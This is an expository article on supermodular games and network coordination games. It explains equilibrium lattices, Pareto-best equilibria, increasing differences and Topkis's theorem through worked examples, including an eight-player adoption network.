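# Supermodular games and how to find the Pareto-best equilibrium in games on networks

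## What is a coordination game on a network?

In a supermodular game, a player gains more from raising their own action when other players raise theirs. In *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities*, Milgrom and Roberts (1990) give technology adoption, arms races, some models of bank runs and some forms of price competition as examples. In a bank run, each depositor has more reason to withdraw when more of the others do. These games often have several equilibria, meaning outcomes in which no player gains by changing only their own action, and one equilibrium can be worse than another for every player. This raises the questions of whether some equilibrium is best for every player and how to find it without trying every possible outcome.

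Coordination games are the simplest supermodular games. Each player wants to take an action if enough others take it, and on a network only the player's neighbours count.

### Two players

Suppose two colleagues each decide whether to adopt a new program for sharing files. Learning the program costs an adopter 0.5, and the program brings a benefit of 1 if the other colleague uses it too. Someone who does not adopt pays nothing and gets nothing. One colleague's payoff is then:

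| | The other adopts | The other does not adopt |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Do not adopt | 0 | 0 |

The colleagues are the players, and each has two actions, adopting (written 1) and not adopting (written 0). A profile lists one action for each player, so this game has four profiles: (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). A best response is an action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. Here each player's best response is to choose the same action as the other player.

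A pure Nash equilibrium is a profile in which every player's action is a best response to the others' actions. The profile (1,1) is an equilibrium because a colleague who dropped out would see their payoff fall from 0.5 to 0. The profile (0,0) is also an equilibrium because a colleague who adopted alone would see their payoff fall from 0 to −0.5. Both colleagues prefer (1,1), but neither can move them there from (0,0) by acting alone.

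In a pure equilibrium, players pick an action outright instead of randomising. If they may randomise, the game has a third equilibrium, in which each colleague adopts with probability one half. This equilibrium is fragile because if one colleague thinks the other is even slightly more likely than not to adopt, adopting for certain becomes the better choice. Vives and Vravosinos (2024), in *Strategic complementarity in games*, cite a general result by Echenique and Edlin that when complementarity is strict, equilibria in which two or more players randomise are unstable under a broad class of learning processes. Such equilibria are usually set aside for this reason, and "equilibrium" without a qualifier means a pure one.

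### From two players to a network

A network is a set of players and the links between pairs of them. Two players who share a link are neighbours, and a player's degree is the number of neighbours they have. *Games on Networks* (Jackson and Zenou, 2012) defines a game on a network as one in which a player's payoff depends only on their own action and their neighbours' actions. A change of action by a more distant player can affect that payoff only indirectly, by leading the players along a chain of links to change their actions too.

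A game can meet this definition without being a coordination game. Jackson and Zenou also describe a game in which the action is to buy a book that friends can easily borrow. A player wants to buy the book only if no neighbour has bought it, so a neighbour's purchase discourages the player from buying.

The file-sharing game can be extended to a network in two ways, which lead to different games. *Games Played on Networks* (Bramoullé and Kranton, 2015) uses one of them, in which each player chooses a single action, plays the two-player game with every neighbour, and earns the sum of the payoffs. An adopter with *d* neighbours, of whom *m* adopt, then earns 0.5·*m* − 0.5·(*d* − *m*), or *m* − *d*/2, so a player wants to adopt when more than half of the neighbours do. In this version the cost of adopting grows with the number of neighbours, which suits a program that must be set up separately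 for each contact.

The other way is to assume that adopting takes a fixed effort, as learning a program does whether three colleagues use it or thirty. A player's choice then depends on the number of adopting neighbours, not their share. In *Network Threshold Games*, Langtry, Taylor and Zhang (2024) call the two versions fractional and absolute threshold games, and trace them to Morris (2000) and Gagnon and Goyal (2017). They treat both as cases of one model in which every player may have a different threshold. Everyone adopting is an equilibrium of the fractional game on any network where each player has at least one neighbour, but in the absolute game a player with fewer neighbours than their threshold never adopts.

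### An example with eight players

The following game uses the absolute rule. Eight players have nine links: 1-2, 1-3, 2-3, 3-4, 4-5, 4-6, 5-6, 6-7 and 7-8. Players 1, 2 and 3 form a triangle, and so do players 4, 5 and 6. The link 3-4 joins the triangles, and a tail runs from player 6 through player 7 to player 8.

| Player | Neighbours | Degree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 1, 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 4 | 3 |
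| 4 | 3, 5, 6 | 3 |
| 5 | 4, 6 | 2 |
| 6 | 4, 5, 7 | 3 |
| 7 | 6, 8 | 2 |
| 8 | 7 | 1 |

An adopter earns the number of adopting neighbours minus 1.5, and a non-adopter earns 0. An adopter therefore earns −0.5 with one adopting neighbour and 0.5 with two, so a player adopts when at least two neighbours do. The number of adopting neighbours is whole, so adopting never earns exactly 0, and each player has exactly one best response to anything the others do.

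We write a profile as the set of players who adopt. The game has exactly four equilibria: nobody, {1,2,3}, {4,5,6} and {1,2,3,4,5,6}. The proof starts at the end of the tail.

Player 8 has only one neighbour and so never adopts. Player 7 would need both 6 and 8 to adopt, so it never adopts either. In the first triangle, player 1 adopts only if 2 and 3 both do, and player 2 adopts only if 1 and 3 both do. Player 3 needs two adopters among 1, 2 and 4, so at least one of them must be 1 or 2, and that player adopts only if the rest of the triangle does. Hence 1, 2 and 3 adopt together or not at all. The same is true of 4, 5 and 6. Player 5 needs both 4 and 6, player 6 needs both 4 and 5 because 7 never adopts, and player 4 needs at least one of 5 and 6 because player 3 alone is not enough.

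All four remaining candidates are equilibria. Every adopter is in a triangle whose members all adopt, so each has at least two adopting neighbours. No other player wants to adopt, because each has at most one adopting neighbour. When only the first triangle adopts, player 4's only adopting neighbour is player 3, and when only the second adopts, player 3's only adopting neighbour is player 4. Player 7's only possible adopting neighbour is player 6.

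The link between the triangles is too weak for adoption to spread from one to the other. If players 1, 2 and 3 have all adopted, players 4, 5 and 6 can stay out indefinitely, because staying out is each player's best response to what the others are doing.

### Higher and lower profiles

The theory ranks one profile higher than another if no player's action is lower in it and at least one player's action is higher. In games with two actions, as set up in *Optimal targeting in super-modular games* (Como, Durand and Fagnani, 2020), this means that the higher profile contains every adopter of the lower one and at least one more. So the equilibrium {1,2,3,4,5,6} is higher than {1,2,3}, but {1,2,3} and {4,5,6} are not comparable, although they have the same number of members. A higher profile is not necessarily better for the players, since in a bank run, for example, the higher action is to withdraw.

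Two profiles have a join and a meet even if they are not comparable. The join takes the higher of each player's two actions, and the meet takes the lower. When profiles are written as sets of adopters, the join is the union and the meet is the intersection. For example, the join of {1,2,3} and {4,5,6} is {1,2,3,4,5,6}, and their meet is the profile in which nobody adopts.

A lattice is an ordered set in which every two elements have a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. The 256 profiles of the eight-player game form a lattice, with joins and meets as the bounds. If two players shared one licence for the program, their possible profiles would be (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1). These do not form a lattice, because no possible profile lies above both (1,0) and (0,1).

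The four equilibria themselves form a diamond-shaped lattice, with {1,2,3,4,5,6} at the top and the empty profile at the bottom. These are the largest and smallest equilibria, because each player's action in any other equilibrium lies between that player's actions in these two, inclusive.

In this example the join of two equilibria is again an equilibrium, but this is not true in general. If we add a link between players 3 and 7, both {1,2,3} and {4,5,6} remain equilibria, since player 7 has only one adopting neighbor in either case. In their join, however, player 7 has two adopting neighbors, 3 and 6, and wants to adopt. The join is therefore no longer an equilibrium, and the lowest equilibrium above both {1,2,3} and {4,5,6} is {1,2,3,4,5,6,7}. Jackson and Zenou note that the equilibria of such a game form a lattice, but that the least upper bound of two equilibria within this lattice may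 be higher than their join.

The lattice of equilibria can have many shapes besides the diamond. Rodriguez Barraquer (2012), in *The Structure of the Lattices of Pure Strategy Nash Equilibria*, shows that for any family of sets of players that forms a lattice under inclusion and meets a certain sparseness condition, some two-action game with complements and no ties has exactly that family as its equilibria.

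### Two things called Pareto-optimal

The order on profiles compares actions, not payoffs. To compare payoffs, economists use Pareto dominance. One profile Pareto-dominates another if every player earns at least as much in it and at least one player earns more. In the two-player game, (1,1) Pareto-dominates (0,0) because each colleague earns 0.5 in (1,1) and 0 in (0,0).

A Pareto-optimal outcome is a profile, in equilibrium or not, that no other profile Pareto-dominates. A Pareto-best equilibrium is an equilibrium that every player likes at least as much as every other equilibrium. This definition compares equilibria only with each other, so a profile that is not an equilibrium can still Pareto-dominate a Pareto-best equilibrium.

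Suppose two players can each pay 3 to produce something worth 2 to each of them. A player who contributes pays 3 and gets back only 2 from that contribution, whatever the other player does, so the only equilibrium is that nobody contributes and both earn 0. Because it is the only equilibrium, it is also the Pareto-best one. Yet if both contributed, each would earn 2 + 2 − 3 = 1. Milgrom and Roberts point out that this is common in the games they study. Even the Pareto-best equilibrium is not a Pareto optimum when payoffs vary smoothly, each player benefits from others' higher actions, and players have room to raise their own.

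Authors use the usual phrase, "Pareto-optimal Nash equilibrium", for both ideas. Oliehoek, Whiteson and Spaan (2011), in *Exploiting Agent and Type Independence in Collaborative Graphical Bayesian Games*, define it as an equilibrium that no other equilibrium dominates, and add that it need not be Pareto-optimal. Bilò and Mavronicolas (2019), in *The Complexity of Computational Problems about Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Win-Lose Games*, define it as an equilibrium that no profile dominates. The equilibrium without contributions meets the first definition but not the second. *Dynamic Set Values for Nonzero Sum Games with Multiple Equilibriums* (2020) uses separate names, "Pareto equilibrium" and "strong Pareto equilibrium". *Fair Data-Exchange Mechanisms* (2026) describes an equilibrium as "Pareto-best among equilibria" and treats global Pareto optimality as a further question.

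Even the definition that Oliehoek and colleagues use is weaker than "Pareto-best". When two firms must settle on a common technical standard and each prefers its own, both standards are undominated equilibria, but neither is best for both firms.

In the eight-player game, {1,2,3,4,5,6} is both Pareto-best and Pareto-optimal. Both properties depend on the full payoffs, not just on when each player adopts. In the network coordination game of Como and colleagues, a player earns 1 for each neighbour who takes the same action, plus a personal bonus or penalty for adopting. Suppose we use such payoffs on the eight-player network, with an adoption penalty of 1 for players with two neighbours, 2 for player 8, and none for players with three neighbours. Each player still adopts exactly when at least two neighbours do, so the four equilibria are the same. But the Pareto-best equilibrium is now the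 smallest one, where nobody adopts. There, every player matches all their neighbours and incurs no penalty, and no profile can give any player more. Player 7, who never adopts, earns 2 in this equilibrium but only 1 when player 6 adopts.

### Why finding an equilibrium is a problem

To check whether a profile is an equilibrium, one goes through the players and sees whether any of them would gain by switching. This is quick for a single profile, but there can be too many profiles to check them all. Eight players with two actions each have 2⁸ = 256 profiles, which a person could check by hand. A hundred players have 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, and a computer checking a billion profiles a second would need about 40 trillion years.

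There is also no known method that quickly finds a pure equilibrium in every game. Some games don't have one. For example, if one player wants to match the other and the other wants to differ, one of them always wants to switch. *Pure Nash Equilibria* (2011) proves that deciding whether a game has a pure equilibrium is NP-complete, even in a very restricted setting. This means that a proposed solution is easy to check, but no known method is fast in every case. The paper also notes that the task is easy when the game is given as a complete table of payoffs, because one can read through the table. For a hundred players, though, that table would have about 10³⁰ entries, whereas a list of links and a rule for payoffs fits on a page.

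A supermodular game always has a largest and a smallest equilibrium under the order on actions. A procedure that updates one player at a time finds the largest when it starts from the highest action profile and the smallest when it starts from the lowest, without searching through all the other profiles. If no player is ever worse off when others raise their actions, the largest equilibrium is Pareto-best.

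*Games of Strategic Complementarities* (Vives, 2007) traces the idea of complementarity to Edgeworth in 1881. Donald Topkis introduced supermodular games in 1979, proved that under suitable conditions they have a largest and a smallest equilibrium, and gave an algorithm for computing both. Xavier Vives brought the approach into economics during the 1980s. His *Nash equilibrium with strategic complementarities* (1990) used lattice methods to prove that equilibria exist and to describe how they are ordered, without the curvature assumptions on payoffs that older existence proofs needed. In the same year, Milgrom and Roberts showed that the largest and smallest equilibria also bound where a wide range of learning processes can end up, and gave the conditions under which all players agree on which equilibrium is best.

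## What makes a game supermodular?

Whether a game is supermodular depends only on its payoffs and the order on its actions, so one can check this before finding any equilibrium. The check uses an inequality about functions on a lattice.

### Supermodular functions and increasing differences

Take a function f that assigns a number to each element of a lattice. Milgrom and Roberts call f supermodular if every two elements x and y satisfy

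f(x) + f(y) ≤ f(x ∧ y) + f(x ∨ y),

where x ∧ y is the meet and x ∨ y is the join. Suppose a bakery can buy a second oven, hire a second baker, or do both. The oven alone adds 2 to its profit, the baker alone adds 3, and the two together add 7. If x is the oven alone and y is the baker alone, the join is both and the meet is neither, so the inequality becomes 2 + 3 ≤ 0 + 7. Moving terms across gives 3 − 0 ≤ 7 − 2. The baker is worth 3 without the oven and 5 with it.

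The inequality restricts a function only when x and y are not comparable. If x is lower than y, then the meet is x, the join is y, and the two sides are equal. Any two numbers are comparable, so every function of a single number is supermodular.

Increasing differences expresses the same idea for a function of two arguments. A function f(x, y) has increasing differences if, whenever x is higher than x′, the difference f(x, y) − f(x′, y) never falls as y rises. In a game, x is a player's own action, y is the list of everyone else's actions, and f is the player's payoff, so the difference is the player's gain from moving up from x′ to x. Yildiz (2024) states in *Supermodular Games* that a function of several arguments is supermodular exactly when it has increasing differences between its arguments and is supermodular within each of them.

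### The four conditions

In Milgrom and Roberts's definition, a game is supermodular if four conditions hold for every player.

1. The player's actions form a complete lattice, which means that every set of actions, and not just every pair, has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound among the available actions. In particular, there is a highest action and a lowest one. The numbers from 0 to 10 form a complete lattice, but the numbers from 0 upwards do not, because they have no highest member.
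2. The payoff has a finite upper bound, changes continuously with the others' actions, and never drops suddenly just as the player's own action reaches a limit. Suppose a player picks a number x from 0 to 1 and earns x, except that choosing exactly 1 earns 0. This player has no best response, since any number below 1 leaves room for a better one.
3. The payoff is supermodular in the player's own action when the others' actions stay fixed. If an action has several parts, such as hours of training and number of licences, raising one part must never reduce the gain from raising another.
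4. The payoff has increasing differences in the player's own action and the others' actions.

The first two conditions hold automatically if each player's actions form a finite lattice, and the third holds if each action is a single number. For a game like the eight-player one, only the fourth is left to check.

The four conditions don't require players to benefit when others raise their actions. For example, the version of the eight-player game with adoption penalties meets all four, and its best equilibrium is the one where nobody adopts.

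### Tests for payoffs

If actions are numbers and payoffs are smooth, the inequality can be checked with derivatives. A cross-derivative measures how the payoff from a small increase in one variable changes as another variable rises. Topkis proved that a twice continuously differentiable function on an interval (a box, if there are several variables) is supermodular if and only if the cross-derivative of every two different variables is at least 0. Milgrom and Roberts use this result to test whether a game is supermodular. Each player's actions must form a closed, bounded interval, and each player's payoff must have non-negative cross-derivatives between any two components of their own action and between any component of their own action and any component of another player's.

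In Yildiz's example of price competition, firm i sets a price p_i, has unit cost c_i, and sells θ − a_i·p_i + Σ b_ij·p_j units, where the sum runs over its competitors. Its profit is (p_i − c_i) times that quantity. The cross-derivative of the profit with respect to p_i and p_j is b_ij, so the game is supermodular as long as no firm sells less when a competitor raises its price.

The test does not restrict the second derivative of a payoff with respect to a single variable, so payoffs need not be concave, meaning that the gain from each further step up need not shrink. Without concavity, a best response can jump from one end of the range to the other.

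When players have finitely many ordered actions, we can compare neighbouring actions instead of taking derivatives. *Low-Rank Payoffs and Limit Uniqueness in Global Games* (2026) defines a two-player game as supermodular if each player's gain from moving up one step is larger when the opponent is one step higher. This is a strict version of increasing differences, which only requires that the gain be no smaller. Checking single steps is enough because any larger move is a sequence of single steps, whose inequalities add up.

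If a player's payoff on each link has increasing differences, then so does the sum over all links, even when each link's payoff is multiplied by a positive weight. Subtracting a cost that depends only on the player's own action preserves increasing differences, because the cost cancels out when one compares the same move against different actions of the others. *Strategic Centrality and the Emergence of Core-Periphery Networks* (2026) uses the same rule for sums to combine the costs and benefits of a player's links in a game where players choose whom to link to. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) considers players who are uncertain about the state of the world and shows that if payoffs satisfy the third and fourth conditions in every state, the players' average payoffs do too. Vives and Vravosinos note, however, that adding payoffs can destroy weaker conditions that use only the ranking of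 a player's payoffs.

### Two network games that pass

In the eight-player example, a player with m adopting neighbours gains m − 1.5 by adopting. This gain rises by 1 when another neighbour adopts and stays the same when a non-neighbour adopts. It never falls, so the fourth condition holds and the game is supermodular.

The version in which players respond to the share of adopting neighbours is also supermodular. *On the equilibrium lattice of supermodular games* (Neary, 2026) uses an example with six players, who each play a two-action game with every neighbour. Two neighbours who both choose the higher action earn 1 − γ each, two who both choose the lower action earn γ each, and a mismatch earns nothing. A player with d neighbours, m of them at the higher action, gains m·(1 − γ) − (d − m)·γ = m − γ·d by choosing the higher action over the lower one. As before, each neighbour who switches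 to the higher action raises this gain by exactly 1. The parameter γ sets the share of neighbours a player needs at the higher action before choosing it too, but doesn't affect whether the game is supermodular.

The linear-quadratic game is the standard example with continuous actions. Player i picks a number x_i of at least 0, such as hours of effort, and earns

a·x_i − x_i²/2 + φ·x_i·(sum of the neighbours' numbers),

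where φ is at least 0. The first term is the direct return on effort, the second its cost, and the third a bonus for working alongside active neighbours. The cross-derivative with respect to x_i and x_j is φ if i and j are neighbours and 0 if they are not, so the game passes the derivative test. With a positive, the best response is a plus φ times the neighbours' sum.

The first condition requires a highest action, but effort has no upper limit, so the game needs a cap on effort. If two linked players have a = 1 and φ = 1, each wants to choose 1 more than the other, so there is no equilibrium without a cap. A cap of 10 hours makes the game supermodular and produces an equilibrium in which both players work 10 hours. With φ = 0.5, both choose 2 with or without that cap. More generally, if φ is small enough for the network, the game has a single equilibrium, and a sufficiently high cap does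 not change it.

A game can be supermodular even if its payoffs aren't concave. Suppose the cost term −x_i²/2 becomes +x_i²/2, so that each extra hour adds more to the payoff than the one before, with a = −3 and a cap of 4 hours. Working 4 hours then gives a payoff of −12 + 8 = −4, plus 4φ times the sum of the neighbours' hours. A player chooses 0 when φ times that sum is below 1 and 4 when it is above 1, and never prefers anything in between. The game is still supermodular because the cross-derivatives haven't changed.

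### Games that fail

Not every game about matching one's neighbours passes. Suppose a player picks option 1, 2 or 3 and earns 1 for each neighbour who picked the same option. Pei, Cao and Zhang (2026), in *Equilibria in heterogeneous multi-strategy network games*, give this payoff to the players they call conformists. For a player with seven neighbours, compare two cases:

| Neighbours' options | Payoff from 1 | Payoff from 2 | Payoff from 3 | Best response |
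|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

When two neighbours moved up from 2 to 3, the player's best response moved down from 2 to 1. The gain from choosing 2 over 1 fell from 1 to −1, which violates increasing differences.

Reordering the options does not help, even if each player gets a different order, because the problem already arises on a single link. Suppose a player and a neighbour match on an option. If it is not the neighbour's highest, the neighbour can move up and break the match, which lowers the player's gain from choosing that option over any lower one. If it is not the neighbour's lowest, the neighbour's move up to it lowers the player's gain from switching to any higher option. A match avoids both problems only if the option is the lowest for both players or the highest for both, so there can be at most two options.

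The game is not supermodular because choosing an option close to a neighbour's is no better than choosing one far from it. Suppose instead that the options are levels, such as software versions, and a player loses the square of the distance to each neighbour's level. The cross-derivative for each link is then 2, so the game is supermodular. With the seven neighbours in the table, the player would choose level 2 in both cases.

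A game that fails the test for supermodularity can still have equilibria. In the three-option game, everyone choosing the same option is an equilibrium. Pei and colleagues also cite an earlier result that a pure equilibrium exists on any network, even if some players can never change their option.

Anti-coordination games violate supermodularity more directly. In Jackson and Zenou's book-buying game, a neighbour's purchase lowers a player's gain from buying. Economists call such actions strategic substitutes, and they call actions that reinforce one another strategic complements.

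### Choosing the order

The modeller chooses the order on actions, and a game may be supermodular under one order but not another. Milgrom and Roberts give the example of an arms race over several periods. The game is supermodular if a higher action means a larger stock of weapons in each period, but not if it means larger purchases in each period. A country that already holds many weapons this year can reach a high stock next year without an expensive rush, so a high stock in either year makes a high stock in the other more worthwhile. But weapons bought this year can make next year's purchases less valuable.

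Reversing the order of one player's actions can turn substitutes into complements. Suppose two firms choose quantities q_1 and q_2, and firm i earns q_i·(θ − q_1 − q_2 − c_i). The cross-derivative is −1, because a competitor's output lowers the price and makes further output less profitable. If we instead define firm 2's action as s_2 = −q_2, so a higher action means producing less, both cross-derivatives become +1 and the game is supermodular. In the largest equilibrium, firm 1 produces its highest equilibrium output and firm 2 its lowest.

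This trick fails with three firms because every pair would need opposite orders, and at least two of the three must have the same order. Yildiz notes that quantity competition among more than two firms cannot be made supermodular.

On a network, only linked players need opposite orders. *When are complements and substitutes dual?* (Neary, 2026) shows when such orders exist for games with two actions. Swapping the names of one player's actions turns substitutes into complements, and complements into substitutes, on each of that player's links. Swapping them for both players on a link leaves that link unchanged. To turn substitutes into complements throughout the network, one must therefore relabel the actions of exactly one player on every link. This is possible if and only if the network is bipartite, meaning that the players divide into two groups and every link runs from one group to the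 other. A network with no cycle of odd length is bipartite. An odd cycle makes the relabelling impossible, because relabelled and unrelabelled players would have to alternate around it. The eight-player network contains triangles, so relabelling cannot turn an anti-coordination game on it into a game of complements.

The book-buying game for four friends in a line, A-B-C-D, becomes supermodular if we relabel the actions so that buying is the higher action for A and C, and not buying is the higher action for B and D. If B moves up by deciding not to buy, A has more reason to move up and buy. In the largest equilibrium, A and C buy, and in the smallest, B and D buy. There is also a third equilibrium, in which A and D buy. Relabelling doesn't change the equilibria because it changes only the names of the actions.

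It follows that every two-action game of substitutes on a bipartite network has a pure equilibrium. Neary proves the converse by constructing, for any other network, a game of substitutes without one. In the construction for a triangle, an adopter earns 1.5, minus 2 if the previous player around the triangle adopts and minus 1 if the next one does. Each player then wants to do the opposite of the previous player, but all three cannot do so at once. Some other games of substitutes on a triangle do have pure equilibria. For example, when three friends who all know each other play the book-buying game, one buys and the other two borrow.

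### An order chosen after the equilibria are known

In *A Characterization of Strategic Complementarities*, Echenique (2001) asks which games qualify if the modeller may choose any order on action profiles, including one that does not come from ordering each player's actions. He drops the conditions on payoffs and requires only that the profiles form a lattice and that best responses rise with the profile.

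Under this definition, any game with two or more pure equilibria qualifies. One can choose an order that puts one equilibrium below every other profile and another above, and leaves the remaining profiles incomparable with each other. Every comparison then involves the lowest or the highest profile. Each of these is an equilibrium, so it is a best response to itself, and any best response to another profile lies between the two. Best responses therefore never fall when the profile rises. The three-option matching game qualifies in this way, although no order on its options makes it supermodular.

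A finite game with exactly one pure equilibrium and unique best responses qualifies if and only if simultaneous best responses never cycle. Echenique also shows that, barring ties in payoffs, a game with two players and two actions each either qualifies or has no pure equilibrium. Matching pennies, in which one player wants to match and the other wants to differ, is the standard example of a game with no pure equilibrium.

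The definition is so broad that it is nearly useless for prediction. The theory of supermodular games limits behaviour to the range between the smallest and largest equilibria. If the modeller has chosen an order that puts two equilibria at the bottom and top of the whole set of profiles, that range excludes nothing. Such an order does not help find equilibria either, because one must know two of them to construct it. In the eight-player game, by contrast, the order comes from the meaning of the actions. The largest equilibrium is {1,2,3,4,5,6}, so players 7 and 8 do not adopt in any equilibrium. Echenique likewise argues that complementarity is of little use for prediction by itself but is a powerful tool when combined with other features of a particular game.

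### Conformists and rebels on one network

Real networks may contain both people who want to match their neighbours and people who want to differ from them. *Equilibria and learning dynamics in mixed network coordination/anti-coordination games* (2021) gave conditions for equilibrium in such networks, based on how cohesive the groups of players are. Two papers from July 2026 extend this work.

In *Network games with heterogeneous players*, Cao, Sánchez and Zhang (2026) let every player have a different two-action payoff table for playing against each neighbour. They show that any such game is equivalent to one with only three types of player: conformists, who follow the majority of their neighbours; rebels, who go against it; and stubborn players, who never change. The conversion adds stubborn neighbours until every threshold is one half. In the eight-player example, players 3, 4 and 6 need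 two adopters among three neighbours, so they already follow the majority. Players 1, 2, 5 and 7 need both of their neighbours to adopt, so each receives an extra neighbour who never adopts. Player 8 is stubborn because one adopting neighbour is never enough to make it adopt.

A network of conformists and stubborn players is supermodular, but a single link between a conformist and a rebel makes it non-supermodular, however the actions are relabelled. When the rebel moves up, the conformist has more reason to move up, but when the conformist moves up, the rebel has less. Swapping either player's action names reverses both effects, so one player always has less reason to move up when the other does.

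Such a network can still have a pure equilibrium. Cao and colleagues prove that one exists if there are no links between conformists and rebels. The conformists then form a supermodular game. Whenever a rebel gains by switching, the number of links on which a rebel differs from a neighbour rises. This number cannot rise forever, so the switching stops at an equilibrium. An equilibrium also exists if, for one of the two actions, at least half of each conformist's neighbours are other conformists or stubborn players who always choose that action. If all conformists choose it, none of them gains by switching, whatever the rebels do, and the rebels' switching stops for the same reason as before.

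If the types are scattered at random over a large, sparse random network, however, there is almost surely no pure equilibrium. One small pattern is enough to rule it out, in which a rebel has three neighbours: two stubborn players fixed on opposite actions and a conformist with no other neighbours. The stubborn players' effects on the rebel cancel out, so the rebel wants to differ from the conformist, while the conformist wants to match the rebel. As the network grows, the probability that this pattern appears somewhere approaches one. The result depends on the random scattering, because if conformists mostly know other conformists, the condition in the previous paragraph can hold in a network of any size.

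Without an equilibrium, behaviour keeps changing. Cao and colleagues approximate the shares of conformists and rebels choosing each action with a pair of differential equations. In this approximation, regular oscillations require the number of conformist–rebel links to exceed twice the square root of the product of the numbers of conformist–conformist and rebel–rebel links. If there are 100 links of each of these last two types, there must be more than 200 conformist–rebel links. When there are few conformist–rebel links, the conformists tend to settle on a common action. Simulations with 1,000 players followed the predicted paths closely, though the errors grew when players' thresholds varied more.

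Pei and colleagues extend the analysis to three or more options, where even a network made up only of conformists is no longer supermodular. On a line or a ring, a pure equilibrium exists if and only if every conformist has at least one neighbour who is a conformist or a stubborn player, so a single conformist between two rebels rules it out. For trees, which are networks without cycles, they give an algorithm that works inwards from the ends and either finds an equilibrium or shows that none exists. Large random networks again almost never have one, under mild conditions on how many neighbours players have. In simulations with three options and 100 to 1,500 players, repeated best responses found an equilibrium less often as the network grew. These frequencies are lower bounds on how often an equilibrium exists, because in a mixed network players' best responses can keep changing even when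 there is one.

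## Why does a player's best action rise when others' actions rise?

Increasing differences in payoffs imply that when others raise their actions, a player's best response rises or stays the same. Topkis proved a general version of this result for a single decision-maker responding to outside circumstances. It applies to games if we treat the other players' actions as those circumstances.

### Topkis's theorem

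Suppose a café owner chooses opening hours x, and the profit f(x, s) also depends on the number of tourists in town, s, a parameter the owner cannot control. Milgrom and Roberts state Topkis's theorem for a function f that is supermodular in x and has increasing differences in x and s. Let x be a best action at s, and x′ a best action at some s′ ≤ s. Then the join x ∨ x′ is also a best action at s, and the meet x ∧ x′ is also a best action at s′. If x is the only best action at s, the join must equal x, so x is at least as high as x′.

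The proof is short when the action is a single number. If x is at least as high as x′, the join is x and the meet is x′, and there is nothing to prove. If x is lower than x′, compare the two actions at both values of the parameter:

0 ≤ f(x′, s′) − f(x, s′) ≤ f(x′, s) − f(x, s) ≤ 0.

The first inequality holds because x′ is a best action at s′, the second follows from increasing differences, and the third holds because x is a best action at s. Both differences are therefore 0, so x and x′ tie at both s and s′. When the parameter rises, a best action can fall only if the decision-maker is indifferent between the old action and the new one.

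In a game, f is one player's payoff and s lists everyone else's actions. In the eight-player example, a player's best response rises from staying out to adopting once at least two neighbours adopt. The theorem covers how one player reacts to given actions of the others. It doesn't cover how equilibria move when circumstances change, because every player then reacts to every other.

### Ties between best responses

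The eight-player game has no ties, but many games do. Suppose a player chooses a level x of 0, 1 or 2 and earns x·s − x², where s is the sum of the neighbours' levels. This is the linear-quadratic game with a = 0 and φ = 0.5, except that payoffs are doubled and only three actions are available. For a player with two neighbours, s runs from 0 to 4:

| s | Payoff from 0 | Payoff from 1 | Payoff from 2 | Best responses |
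|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | −4 | {0} |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −2 | {0, 1} |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | {1} |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | {1, 2} |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 4 | {2} |

Moving from action 0 to 1 changes the player's payoff by s − 1, and moving from 1 to 2 changes it by s − 3, so ties occur at s = 1 and s = 3. At each tie, two actions are best responses, so we need a way to compare sets to describe how best responses change with s.

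The usual way to compare sets of best actions is the strong set order. A set B is at least as high as a set A in this order if, for every a in A and b in B, the join of a and b is in B and their meet is in A. For numbers, the join is the larger of the two and the meet is the smaller. Each set in the table is at least as high as the one before it. But {1, 3} is not at least as high as {0, 2}, because the larger of 2 and 1 is 2, which is not in {1, 3}. By Topkis's theorem, the set of best actions rises in the strong set order when the parameter rises.

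It follows that the largest and smallest best responses both rise. Let a be the largest member of A and b the largest member of B. Their join belongs to B, so it is at most b, and therefore a is at most b. The same argument with meets works for the smallest members. In the table, the largest best responses are 0, 1, 1, 2, 2 and the smallest are 0, 0, 1, 1, 2.

This makes sense only if a set of best responses has a largest member, which also follows from the theorem. When s and s′ are equal, the theorem implies that the join of any two best responses to the same actions is again a best response. With finitely many actions, joining all the best responses one after another produces the largest. Milgrom and Roberts prove that a largest and a smallest best response also exist with infinitely many actions, under the first three conditions in their definition of a supermodular game.

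A player who breaks ties arbitrarily may move down when others move up. Vives and Vravosinos note that this cannot happen if increasing differences are strict, meaning the gain from moving up always grows when another player moves up. On a network, however, the gain stays the same when a distant player moves. Suppose s = 1 in the table and the player has chosen 1. If a distant player moves up, s is still 1, and the player may switch to 0, which is also a best response. A player who always takes the largest best response stays at 1.

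### Actions with several parts

When an action has several parts, increasing differences alone don't guarantee that a player's best action rises when others' actions rise. Suppose an office worker can learn a new file-sharing program and can also keep paying for an old one. The new program alone is worth the number of neighbours who have adopted it minus 1.5, and the old one alone is worth 0.5. Having both lowers their combined value by 1, because the worker must keep two sets of files up to date.

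| Adopting neighbours | Neither | Old only | New only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |

Each additional neighbour who adopts the new program adds 1 to the gain from adopting it and leaves the gain from keeping the old one unchanged, so payoffs have increasing differences. Yet the best response changes from "old only" to "new only", which raises one part of the action and lowers the other.

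*A Comment on "Monotone Comparative Statics"* (Amir and Rietzke, 2025) separates two effects of raising a parameter. The direct effect is the change in each part of the action when the other parts are held fixed, and the indirect effect comes from the parts' influence on one another. Here the direct effect makes the new program more attractive, and the indirect effect makes the old one less attractive because the two are substitutes. If the payoff is supermodular in the player's own action, the indirect effect reinforces the direct one.

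The general proof has one more inequality than the proof for a single number:

0 ≤ f(x′, s′) − f(x ∧ x′, s′) ≤ f(x′, s) − f(x ∧ x′, s) ≤ f(x ∨ x′, s) − f(x, s) ≤ 0.

The third inequality is new. It is the definition of supermodularity in x with the terms rearranged. The others hold for the same reasons as before. All the differences are 0, so the join is as good as x at s, and the meet is as good as x′ at s′. The third inequality fails for the office worker with three adopting neighbours, because learning the new program adds 1.5 without the old one but only 0.5 with it.

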